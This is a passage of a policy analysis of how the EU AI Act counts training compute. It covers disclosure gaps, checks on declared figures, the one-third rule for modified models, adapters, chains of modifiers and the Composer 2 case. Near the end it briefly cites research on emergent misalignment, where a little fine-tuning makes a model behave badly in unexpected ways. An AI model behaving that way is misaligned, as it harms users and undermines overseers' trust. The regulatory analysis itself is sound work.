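Developers can release a model's parameters without publishing its training history, so even an open model's training compute may have to be estimated from outside. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) states that open-source models "by definition, have exact FLOPs counts available", but its own table lists the training details of Mistral's open model as undisclosed and cites outside researchers for the totals of Qwen-72B, Falcon-180B and Llama-3-70B.

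The transparency index is the best recent evidence of what developers disclose. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including the compute used for the final training run, the type and amount of hardware, dataset size and basic model properties. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The fall may be partly due to changes in method, since the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs published its compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had one of the three highest scores.

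Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs had an average transparency score of 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more widely used, averaged 30. The eight companies with closed flagship models averaged about 35, so by this measure the most influential open developers were slightly less transparent than the closed ones. The scores cover many topics, from data sources to whistleblower policies, so they are only indirect evidence about compute.

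There seems to be no comparable survey for 2026. DeepSeek-V4, K2-Horizon and Motif 3 came with token counts, but the model card for Kimi K3 had none. These examples are too few to estimate how often developers disclose token counts, and they probably over-represent developers who publish long technical reports.

### What providers must tell the Commission

The law partly makes up for this lack of disclosure, mostly for the largest models. When a provider notifies the European Commission that a model meets or will meet the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the notification should give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Two significant figures are more precise than the estimate itself, since 2.3 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 differ by about 4 percent, while the Commission allows an error of 30 percent.

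The Commission does not require providers to submit the inputs to the calculation. Erben and colleagues had recommended asking for the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the number format, the architecture, the size of the dataset and the planned training time. A regulator could repeat the calculation with those details. The Commission strongly advises providers to supply some of them, such as the numbers of parameters and training examples, but only when a provider argues that its model should not be in the systemic-risk category. A provider that accepts the classification can send much less.

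Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, to keep technical documentation. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to Erben and colleagues' summary of Annex XI, the documentation must include the training compute, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption. These details are enough for a regulator to compare several estimates of the same training run.

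The Commission can also demand information under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model under Article 93. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify it, the Commission can still classify the model as a systemic-risk model, and the provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition.

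Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, even though its training compute was nearly four times the threshold. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b three days after the cut-off, so the later deadline does not apply to it.

### An exemption that depends on an unrecorded number

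The documentation exemption for free and open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, so whether a provider must record its training compute can depend on how much compute it used. A provider that wrongly believes its model is below the threshold may have no Annex XI documentation that would reveal the mistake.

Open release makes a model's structure largely transparent but reveals much less about its training. The legislators exempted open models on the grounds that release already makes them transparent, but the European Commission recognises this gap for copyright, where exempt providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The same argument applies to the number of training tokens, but exempt providers do not have to produce the document that would record the compute.

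The gap is narrower than the wording of the exemption suggests, because under the Commission's guidelines providers should estimate training compute and document the estimate before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider should keep monitoring its compute for as long as the model is in use. A careful provider will therefore have a record, whatever its licence. But the guidelines are not binding, and a provider with an estimate below the threshold doesn't have to send it to anyone.

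The exemption also leaves intact the Commission's power to request information. The AI Office can ask the provider of an open model how many tokens it used, but first needs a reason to suspect that model. A downloaded model's parameter count can provide that reason. Models with a few billion active parameters are unlikely to have crossed the threshold through their own training, so the AI Office can concentrate on those with more than about 30 billion. The gpt-oss case is a reason not to apply that limit too strictly. If developers really do train on 121 trillion tokens, a model needs only 14 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP.

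The short formula puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3 percent below the threshold, but outsiders can calculate this only because DeepSeek voluntarily published a token count. Without it, they could have worked out little more than that a model with 49 billion active parameters needs 34 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. Requiring exempt providers to publish their token counts would give outsiders most of the information they lack. It would reveal little about the providers' methods, and many already publish the figure.

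### Checking a declared figure

The AI Office can check a figure by comparing it with estimates from other methods. Erben and colleagues suggest that a difference of more than a factor of ten between a provider's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates would be evidence of non-compliance. This test could miss large understatements. If a model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, its provider could report 8 × 10^24 by one method and the true figure by the other, and the two would differ by only a factor of five.

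The test can also raise suspicion about an honest provider. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.2 1B give two estimates that differ almost exactly tenfold, yet nothing suggests that Meta misreported the figures. A smaller gap, such as threefold, would be a better threshold for asking for an explanation, but a gap of any size should not count as proof of deception.

A dishonest provider can make the two methods agree by dividing both its token count and its chip hours by five. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing figures from the same provider cannot reliably detect fraud. Open distribution makes the deception slightly harder because the parameter count is public, whereas the provider of an API model could understate that too. The regulator could look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but a distilled model would also do so without any fraud.

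Records from cloud companies come from someone other than the provider. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and whether a fast network connected them, which suggests a large training run. A regulator can use this information to estimate a rough upper limit on the compute the customer could have used for training there. A provider can avoid the check by splitting its work among several cloud companies. The check is also less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google.

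There are legal obstacles too. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand such data from cloud companies, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version in which a provider asks its cloud company for records and submits them as proof. This would help honest providers in a dispute, but dishonest ones would decline, and the AI Office could infer little from their refusal because they would have no legal duty to take part.

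Employees can reveal things that outsiders cannot calculate, such as a large stock of discarded synthetic data. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues also want secure channels for anonymous reports from staff at AI developers and cloud companies. Whistleblowing may be the most promising way to catch deliberate under-reporting, since a large training run involves many people. But it is hard to rely on, because a whistleblower has to know both how much compute the company used and what figure it reported, and EU law may offer little practical protection to an engineer who works in California or Hangzhou.

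The strongest check would be a record made by the chips. Under some proposals, chips would log their own activity and inspectors would compare the logs with declared training runs. Erben and colleagues judge that the necessary technology is not yet available, and that using it fully would require cooperation among governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

### The AI Office's capacity

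There is little public evidence yet of how the AI Office checks compute figures in practice, although its full enforcement powers have applied since August 2026. Its stated approach relies heavily on cooperation. The European Commission encourages providers to stay in informal contact while they train their models, and expects those with systemic-risk models to report without being asked. If a company signs an approved code of practice, the Commission will focus on whether it follows the code. Companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information. This saves staff time, but it bases scrutiny on who signed, which has no obvious connection to whose compute figures are wrong.

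Outsiders can supply some of the missing capacity. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can issue a formal alert about a model, and the Commission can then designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities or impact. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can also file complaints against its provider. A researcher's estimate has no legal force, but it could prompt an alert or a complaint.

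The number of models to supervise is likely to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 released models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and warns that regulators may build too little capacity if they underestimate the number. The AI Office will not have to treat every variant separately, because the Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as one model. Even so, the forecast is far above the 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues think a threshold should single out.

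They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly for this reason. The same forecast puts 45 to 148 models above that level by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, so a tenfold increase would only halve the AI Office's workload. It would also exclude most of the models that outsiders find hardest to classify today, whose estimates are close to 10^25 FLOP.

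## Counting compute added after download

People who download a model and then train, merge or compress it have to count the added compute themselves, because nobody keeps a central log of that work. By contrast, a provider that offers fine-tuning only through an API can add up the tokens in its customers' jobs from its own logs.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't say when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as a sign of such a change.

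The Commission expects a change of this size to matter to regulators and to companies that build on the model, so both should have documentation of it. The modifier has probably also used a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright. If the original model posed systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change.

The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given text takes more compute than training a small one on the same text. For a dense language model that stays the same size, the number of parameters cancels out:

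6 × P × added tokens > ⅓ × 6 × P × original tokens

The modifier therefore becomes a provider after adding a third of the original number of tokens. This treats large and small models equally, as the Commission intended, but lets people who modify heavily trained models add more tokens before they become providers. In the Commission's examples, Model G was trained on 10 trillion tokens and Model E on 36 trillion. Training on another 5 trillion tokens would make someone the provider of a modified Model G, but not of a modified Model E.

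A modifier who exceeds the compute threshold has limited duties if the original model does not have systemic risk. The documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need only cover the added data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

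### When the original figure is missing

Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier reaches the one-third threshold after training the model on 5 trillion more tokens.

If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The 70-billion-parameter model is in the second group, so its threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 79 billion tokens. This is 63 times lower than the threshold based on its actual training compute. At the rate Erben and colleagues use, reaching the fixed threshold costs about $23,000, compared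 with about $1.5 million for the other.

For models above the usual thresholds, the fallback is always stricter than the real rule, by up to a factor of 100. The fallback limit also jumps at the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier can add up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to a systemic-risk model whose compute is unknown, but only a hundredth of that to a slightly smaller model without that classification.

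For a downloaded model, the missing figure is usually the number of training tokens. The guidelines don't specify how rough a compute estimate can be before the fallback applies. Few outsiders can estimate compute to within 30 percent, the accuracy required of providers, but accepting any estimate would give modifiers a reason to guess high.

A well-supported minimum token count would be a sensible compromise. If the modifier can show that the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on at least 5 trillion tokens, the line is at least 1.7 trillion tokens. Using this minimum cannot set the line too high, and the result is still 21 times the fallback. The original provider could remove the problem by publishing its token count.

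The rule uses the narrow definition of training compute for ordinary models and the cumulative one for systemic-risk models. Someone who fine-tunes an ordinary model on text from a larger model therefore doesn't count the compute that generated the text. The rule's cross-reference points to a paragraph about enforcement, apparently because the numbering changed.

### Adapters

Many people modify downloaded models without changing the original parameters. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they insert small new matrices into some of the layers and train only those. They can publish the trained matrices, called an adapter, as a separate file that a library combines with the original model.

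Training an adapter takes less compute than full training, but not much less. The frozen parameters still take about 4 FLOP each per token. For a 700-million-parameter adapter on the same 70-billion-parameter model, each token takes:

4 × 70 billion + 6 × 700 million = 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP

| | Original compute known | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Training all parameters | 5 trillion tokens | 79 billion tokens |
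| Training the adapter only | 7.4 trillion tokens | 117 billion tokens |

Counting only the adapter's parameters would wrongly put the first line at 500 trillion tokens, which nobody would reach.

Some variants change even less of the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes BitFit, which trains only the model's bias terms, and prompt tuning, which trains only some extra input values. Both still pass errors back through most or all of the model, so they save little computation per token. QLoRA saves memory by storing the frozen parameters in four bits, but the Commission counts operations equally at any precision.

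In practice, adapters fall far below the threshold. Training this adapter on 100 million tokens would take about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/74,000 of the 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP allowed. The guidelines also leave open whether someone who publishes only an adapter has supplied a modified model or just an accessory to another provider's model.

### A chain of modifiers

The rule works less well when several organizations modify a model in turn. Suppose a university downloads the 70-billion-parameter model, adds 30 percent to its training compute and uploads the result. A start-up then does the same to the university's version, and a bank does the same to the start-up's. The three organizations have no connection to one another.

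| | Compute added (FLOP) | New total (FLOP) | Addition as share of model received | Addition as share of first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 1.9 × 10^24 | 8.2 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| Start-up | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | 30% | 39% |
| Bank | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.38 × 10^25 | 30% | 51% |

The total more than doubles. If "original model" means the model each modifier received, none of the three modifiers becomes a provider, but if it means the first model, both the start-up and the bank do.

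The guidelines don't define "original model" for chains of modifications. But the fallback refers to "the provider of the original model", and the university is not a provider because it stayed below the threshold. This suggests that the original model is the first one or, more exactly, the most recent version that has a provider. One drawback of this reading is that the start-up may not know that the university's model was based on another. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, because ten modifiers could each add 30 percent of the first model's compute and quadruple the total without any of them crossing the threshold.

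The start-up's version also passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the original model's training compute counts towards its total. If the start-up is not a provider, nobody has a clear duty to notify the Commission, because the original developer's model is still below the threshold, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that crossing 10^25 FLOP is itself a significant change in systemic risk, but its guidelines don't say this.

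An earlier draft of the guidelines covered this case. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) opened in April 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) summarises its proposal for modifiers. Someone who modified an ordinary model would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original and added compute together exceeded 10^25, as they did for the start-up. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* welcomed this test because it stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among several actors. The final guidelines have no such test for modifiers and don't explain why.

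In other respects, the draft was much stricter than it needed to be. Its threshold for ordinary models was a third of 10^22 FLOP, regardless of the original model's size. Someone modifying the 70-billion-parameter model would have reached it after training on about 8 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the final rule. The Commission could have kept the combined test without this threshold.

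According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), earlier working documents applied the one-third threshold to the original provider's changes too, but the final text appears to have dropped this. If a single company made all three additions to its own model, they would therefore all belong to the same model, and the company would have to notify the Commission once it knew that the total would pass 10^25. Work that contractors do on the company's behalf counts as its own.

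### A lower line that adds up

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose counting fine-tuning towards a compute threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Three successive additions of 5 percent would count, since they compound to 15.8 percent. They wrote the rule for the American executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, before the order was revoked.

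They get the figure from the Chinchilla study of how prediction errors shrink as compute grows. They put the random variation in a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction error, at about 1 percent, so a drop of 2 percent is probably a real improvement. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15, the necessary increase in compute is:

0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) = 1.144, or 14.4 percent

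By the same formula, adding a third more compute lowers the loss by about 4 percent, and the chain of three modifiers lowers it by about 11 percent. The Commission gives no comparable calculation for its one-third threshold.

The formula is a weak basis for either line, though. It describes models trained from scratch, whose size and data grow together, while fine-tuning usually adds data to a model of fixed size and aims to improve particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. One of their examples also seems wrong. They state that a 15 percent rule would make the American threshold apply to models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but such a model would need nearly six times its original compute in fine-tuning to reach that threshold.

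Their better argument is that a line at 15 percent would not affect ordinary users, because fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. They estimate that reaching the line for a model at the American threshold would cost over $15 million, which only large organisations could afford. This argument doesn't hold in the EU, where the rule also covers people who modify much smaller models. California and New York count fine-tuning towards their thresholds but have no separate line for people who modify models.

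Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to adjust for methods that reuse existing models. They suggest allowing for compute savings of up to about tenfold for distillation and similar techniques, and 20 to 76 percent for model expansion, which enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. These adjustments would make the count better reflect the model's capabilities, but it would no longer measure only the operations performed. They acknowledge that their estimates need more research.

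### Composer 2

The European Commission expected that few modifications would initially reach its one-third threshold. Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026, apparently did. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model as Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to update all its parameters.

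According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. If so, Cursor added about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the amount that makes a modifier a provider. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the pre-training, which is less clear. Some of the added compute must have gone into generating answers during reinforcement learning, which the narrow definition may not count. But eight ninths of Cursor's added compute would have to be excluded to bring the modification down to the threshold.

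The final model may also be above 10^25 FLOP. If the base model provided a quarter of the total compute, it needed only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the final model to reach that level. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens uses about that much, and several developers have recently reported training on more tokens. This is a rough inference from one fraction that Robinson stated, and it assumes the fraction refers to operations, not chip hours or money.

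Cursor's legal position also depends on whether Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. The April 2025 draft suggested that a model trained only on code might be too narrow to qualify. The final guidelines omit that example and treat code as text. Hacker and Holweg argue that coding is not a narrow ability, because programs for banks, hospitals and weapons involve very different tasks and risks. Composer 2 also started from a general model, and specialised training rarely removes everything a model could do before.

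Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement, rather than simply downloading it, according to Moonshot's statement (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The Commission looks partly at who controls the parameters, but on a hosted platform, a third company may hold the files while the customer decides how to train them. Cursor seems to be the modifier, since it chose the data and the training method, but the guidelines mention only fine-tuning through an API.

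### Merged and compressed copies

Some modifications take almost no compute. Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models takes one addition and one multiplication per parameter, about as many operations as either model needs to process a single token. Under the one-third rule, merging models will never make anyone a provider if only that arithmetic counts, but it nearly always will if the training of the second model counts as part of modifying the first.

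The annex includes inherited training in a merged model's cumulative total, but the one-third rule refers to compute "used for the modification", and the guidelines don't connect the two. A fair compromise would count only the training the second model received after the shared base. If two models each received 20 percent more training than the base they share, merging them would add 20 percent of the base's training compute to either one, and the person who merged them would stay below the one-third threshold.

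Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Simple rounding takes a few operations per parameter. Some methods also run the model on sample text to choose the best rounding. Running the 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 15 million times less than the threshold. Uploading a quantised copy therefore does not make someone a provider by this measure.

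In their text, Pacchiardi and colleagues list compute among the measures that apply to every kind of modification, but their table marks it as not applicable to quantisation. The table is closer to the truth, because the number of bits removed is a better guide than compute to how much quantisation has changed the model.

Pruning also complicates the rule. If someone prunes the 70-billion-parameter model to half its size and retrains it, each token takes half as many operations, so they can train on 10 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, instead of 5 trillion. The Commission's argument for a relative threshold is based on the assumption that a model stays the same size.

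### Family records

To apply the rule to a chain of modified models, a modifier has to know which model came first, how much compute it took to train, and how much each later modifier added. Hubs often have a place to name the parent model, but uploaders can leave it blank. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, Hugging Face listed more than a million models in December 2024, including over 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama. Both numbers have almost certainly grown in the two years since.

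Even a well-known company can fail to disclose a model's parent. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it did not mention the parent, Kimi K2.5, an omission its co-founder Aman Sanger later called "a miss", The Decoder reports. The connection came out within days because people examined the model, but few models on a hub attract that much attention. Someone with the files of two models can compare their parameters, and a close match suggests a common ancestor, but the differences don't reveal how much compute produced them.

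The law does little to make modifiers record the compute they add after download. Under the guidelines, a modifier below the compute threshold has no provider duties. A modifier who crosses the threshold can often use the documentation exemption for open-source models, and the mandatory training summary is meant to describe the data rather than count operations.

A provider could try to require records of added compute through its licence. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that providers of commercial models restrict the changes a customer may make, or require compensation if a customer's breach leads to a fine. It warns that such terms could cause problems for open-source models, whose exemption depends on users' freedom to modify and distribute them. The Commission does allow an open licence to require credit to the original authors, which would preserve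 the name of the first model but not a record of the compute that later users added.

Hubs are better placed to collect the information. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, argues that the AI Act barely addresses platforms that host large numbers of models, although they could be pivotal for monitoring risk and sharing information. A hub could ask each uploader for the parent model, how many tokens they added and how many parameters they trained. Those three figures are usually enough for a rough calculation. Uploaders could still give false answers, but most missing records are probably missing because nobody asked for them.

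### Comparing behaviour instead

Another approach is to test whether the modified model behaves differently from the original. This requires only the first and last models in a chain, so it works even if nobody recorded the steps between them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring each model's level in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences between models. If the university, the start-up and the bank each raise a different ability by 0.4 points, the last model is 1.2 points from the first. Counting only the largest single change would give 0.4. Changes can also cancel out. If the start-up undoes the university's change, the distance returns to zero, which is reasonable for a test of behaviour.

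They also consider comparing answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option and corrects for agreement by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA measures how much two models agree beyond what chance would produce. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show. If two models agree at a level of 0.85 and chance would produce 0.60, the score is 0.625. CAPA can detect narrow changes that leave overall ability levels the same, but its score depends heavily on the choice of questions. The researchers prefer ability levels because the law defines general-purpose models by their range of tasks.

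Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set a threshold for either measure. They regard that choice as a policy decision, and they acknowledge that testing could be moderately burdensome. To reduce the work, they suggest experiments that apply one modification method at different strengths, such as LoRA with more and more data, and check whether compute or another simple measure predicts the change in ability. A regulator could then set a separate compute threshold for each common method. On their account, a single threshold for all methods is hard to justify, partly because removing an ability from a model is much easier than adding one.

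Their preferred test also has a serious gap, because it can miss a model that keeps the same abilities but becomes more likely to use them harmfully. The researchers leave measuring such tendencies to future work. Hacker and Holweg consider such a shift the main danger of small modifications. They point to research on emergent misalignment, in which a little fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways, and conclude that a change can't be assumed harmless just because it used a small dataset or few operations.

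In response to the April 2025 draft, Hacker and Holweg proposed keeping the one-third compute threshold but adding a short risk assessment, which they call consequence scanning. A modifier could become a provider by exceeding the threshold or failing the assessment. Fine-tuning on carefully selected industrial data would normally pass the assessment, while fine-tuning on hate speech would fail, however little compute it used. Their objection to the draft applies equally to the final rule.

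The risk assessment would catch cases that no count of operations can, but it would lack the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive. Every modifier, including a hobbyist who uploads an adapter in an afternoon, would have to judge which risks are serious enough. Someone who deliberately makes a model more harmful is also unlikely to report it. However, the AI Office doesn't have to rely on the modifier's assessment of a downloadable model, because it can download the original and modified versions and test them itself.

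## Why no agreed method had formed, and what the 2025 guidelines settled

Lawmakers adopted compute thresholds before there was an agreed way to count training compute. The American executive order of October 2023 did not list what to include, and the EU's AI Act of June 2024 gave only three examples, in recital 111. The European Commission published its final guidelines on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before providers' duties began to apply.

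### Thresholds without a method

Detailed technical work on the EU rules started late. The Commission's Joint Research Centre began an internal study of the general-purpose AI rules only after negotiators reached their final agreement in December 2023, according to the editors' account in the study by Erben and colleagues. The internal study concluded that more scientific work was needed, and the centre then ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. The 10^25 threshold was already law by the time the pool produced its six reports, including the one on training compute.

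In 2024, Heim and Koessler noted that no standardised method existed. As a stopgap, they suggested following the Frontier Model Forum's brief and counting only pre-training compute. They gave three reasons for leaving out later stages. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute, and no comparable evidence supported a total that included later stages. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, often after someone else has released it, which makes repeated measurement impractical.

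In 2024, Recital 111 of the law already required the compute count to include fine-tuning and synthetic data. Heim and Koessler, two of the leading writers on compute thresholds, advised regulators to ignore both. They guessed that the law included them because other researchers had found that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The Forum's brief was the closest thing to a shared method, but it was voluntary.

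The experts' study came out after the guidelines and still lists "the need for standardised methodologies" among the open challenges.

### Why nobody had settled it earlier

The best-supported explanation is that no legal obligation had depended on a model's training compute. Researchers used it to chart the growth of AI, which requires only a rough figure. When compute grows fourfold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misplaces a model on the chart by six months, and a 30 percent error misplaces it by a little over two. When a law sets a compute threshold, either error can determine whether a company has to notify a regulator. Heim and Koessler found many papers on trends in compute but only a few on using it in regulation.

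Secrecy made the problem worse. Erben and colleagues based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. In its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025), the German research-information institute FIZ Karlsruhe reports that, in a sample of published models, parameter counts were usually easy to find but token counts were harder, even for the top model on a popular Hugging Face leaderboard. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level when the guidelines came out. Another 126, nearly two fifths of the candidates, might have reached that level, but outsiders could not tell.

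The Frontier Model Forum's members had their own training logs and still agreed on only a short set of principles, so secrecy doesn't explain why nobody wrote a method down. Outsiders lacked the data to test a method on real training runs.

Changing techniques explain the lack of an agreed method after 2024 better than they explain why none had formed earlier. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for at least 90 percent of training compute, so a rule that counted only pre-training would have worked quite well. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, three months after the Act's adoption. By 2025, Epoch AI was reporting that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. It also described how Kimi K2's developers had models write whole practice environments, with tasks,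 tools and marking schemes. Existing counting rules don't clearly cover this work. Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

The lack of an agreed method was partly a result of policy. The Commission had not asked any standards body to write a counting method, and still has not, but it had the power to set one itself. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets it adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules that fill in the details of a law, on how to measure and calculate the figures in providers' technical documentation, including training compute. The Commission has relied on non-binding guidelines instead. This was a defensible choice while techniques were changing so quickly, because guidelines are easier to revise.

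Such a delegated act would also help less with downloadable models than with others, because providers that qualify for the open-source exemption do not have to produce the documentation.

### Whether library distribution was a cause

Regulators had no settled method for measuring training compute, whether a model was distributed through software libraries or only through an API, so library distribution did not cause the problem. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the working paper of April 2025, lists software libraries and APIs as the first two of nine ways to place a model on the market and applies the same counting rules to all nine.

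Distribution did matter for later training. Heim and Koessler favored stopping the count at pre-training partly because downstream developers do so much of the fine-tuning, and many of them work from downloaded files. FIZ Karlsruhe met a similar difficulty when the AI Office asked how many models a threshold would cover. It declined to estimate, partly because a single Hugging Face entry can stand for several adapted or compressed variants.

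Otherwise, downloading mainly makes the missing information easier to notice, because the token count is often the only input a downloader lacks.

### The April 2025 draft

The AI Office's working paper was the first official EU description of how to calculate training compute. It let providers choose between the hardware-based and architecture-based approaches. It also allowed any approximation that changed the result by less than 5 percent, the same figure the Frontier Model Forum had used.

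In one example, the AI Office applied both approaches to a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The architecture-based formula gave 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP. The other calculation used the developer's statement that 300 billion tokens took 3,456 hours on A100 chips, or about 35,000 hours for the full run. With the reported utilisation of 56 percent, this gave 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

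The AI Office treated this as confirmation, but it is confirmation only if the developer did not derive its utilisation figure from its own count of operations. The final guidelines contain no example that uses both approaches, so providers have none to follow when comparing them.

The working paper then used the same 56 percent for an unrelated image generator and estimated its training compute at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The final guidelines use the same chip hours for what appears to be the same model, but they assume 50 percent and so give 10^23 FLOP.

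### What respondents said about measurement

The consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025. FIZ Karlsruhe responded that training compute was not the best metric and should not be used alone. It objected that preparatory work such as distillation made the total unclear, and that providers would design their models to stay below any limit. It also pointed out that relevant documents or worked examples supplied by a user with a question can make a model perform much better without adding to its training compute.

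FIZ Karlsruhe's main example is weaker than these arguments. The institute cited reports that OpenAI's o4-mini had about 8 billion parameters and calculated that such a model would need at least 400 billion training tokens to reach the draft's threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The usual formula gives about 210 billion. Developers use trillions of tokens, far more than either figure, so an 8-billion-parameter model would almost certainly have been over the threshold, although the institute suggested it would be under.

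FIZ Karlsruhe proposed benchmarks or a risk assessment as alternatives. If the Commission insisted on compute, the institute wanted two thresholds. Models below the lower one would be exempt, models above the higher one would be covered, and officials would weigh other evidence for those in between. That would have suited downloaded models, because outsiders can often estimate their compute only within a wide range, but it would have left more providers unsure whether their models were covered.

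FIZ Karlsruhe's most useful suggestion for library distribution was that open-source providers should publish a model's training FLOP if the law used compute as its metric. The figure would be part of the usage information they have to publish to qualify for the documentation exemption. Developers would already know the number, and people who build on a model could use it to check whether the law covered that model.

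*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry response in the German parliament's lobby register, accepted compute as a practical measure for the time being. Like Heim and Koessler a year earlier, it noted that there was no standard method, so companies' figures might not be comparable. It asked the AI Office to support international work on a standard and, until one existed, to accept any robust estimate with an explanation.

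The same response opposed counting the compute behind synthetic data, on the grounds that developers seldom use all the text they generate and cannot isolate the compute for the part they keep. The final rule avoids that difficulty by counting discarded samples too, so a developer needs only the total for the whole batch. Buyers of someone else's data may still have to guess that total.

The response also called for the Commission to drop the draft's test for modified models, which added the original and new compute together. It argued that a small company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model by making a minor change to a model just below the 10^25 threshold, and might avoid even safety improvements for that reason. Modifiers also often could not know the original figure, it said, because providers would disclose it only to authorities. Nothing published links the test's removal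 to this response, but the response gives the clearest available argument for it. The Commission did not adopt the response's request to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 before August 2025.

### From 10^22 to 10^23

The draft had presumed that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP. That threshold was based on four models, three with about a billion parameters and one with 3.8 billion. Their training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of 40, so these examples could have justified a wide range of thresholds.

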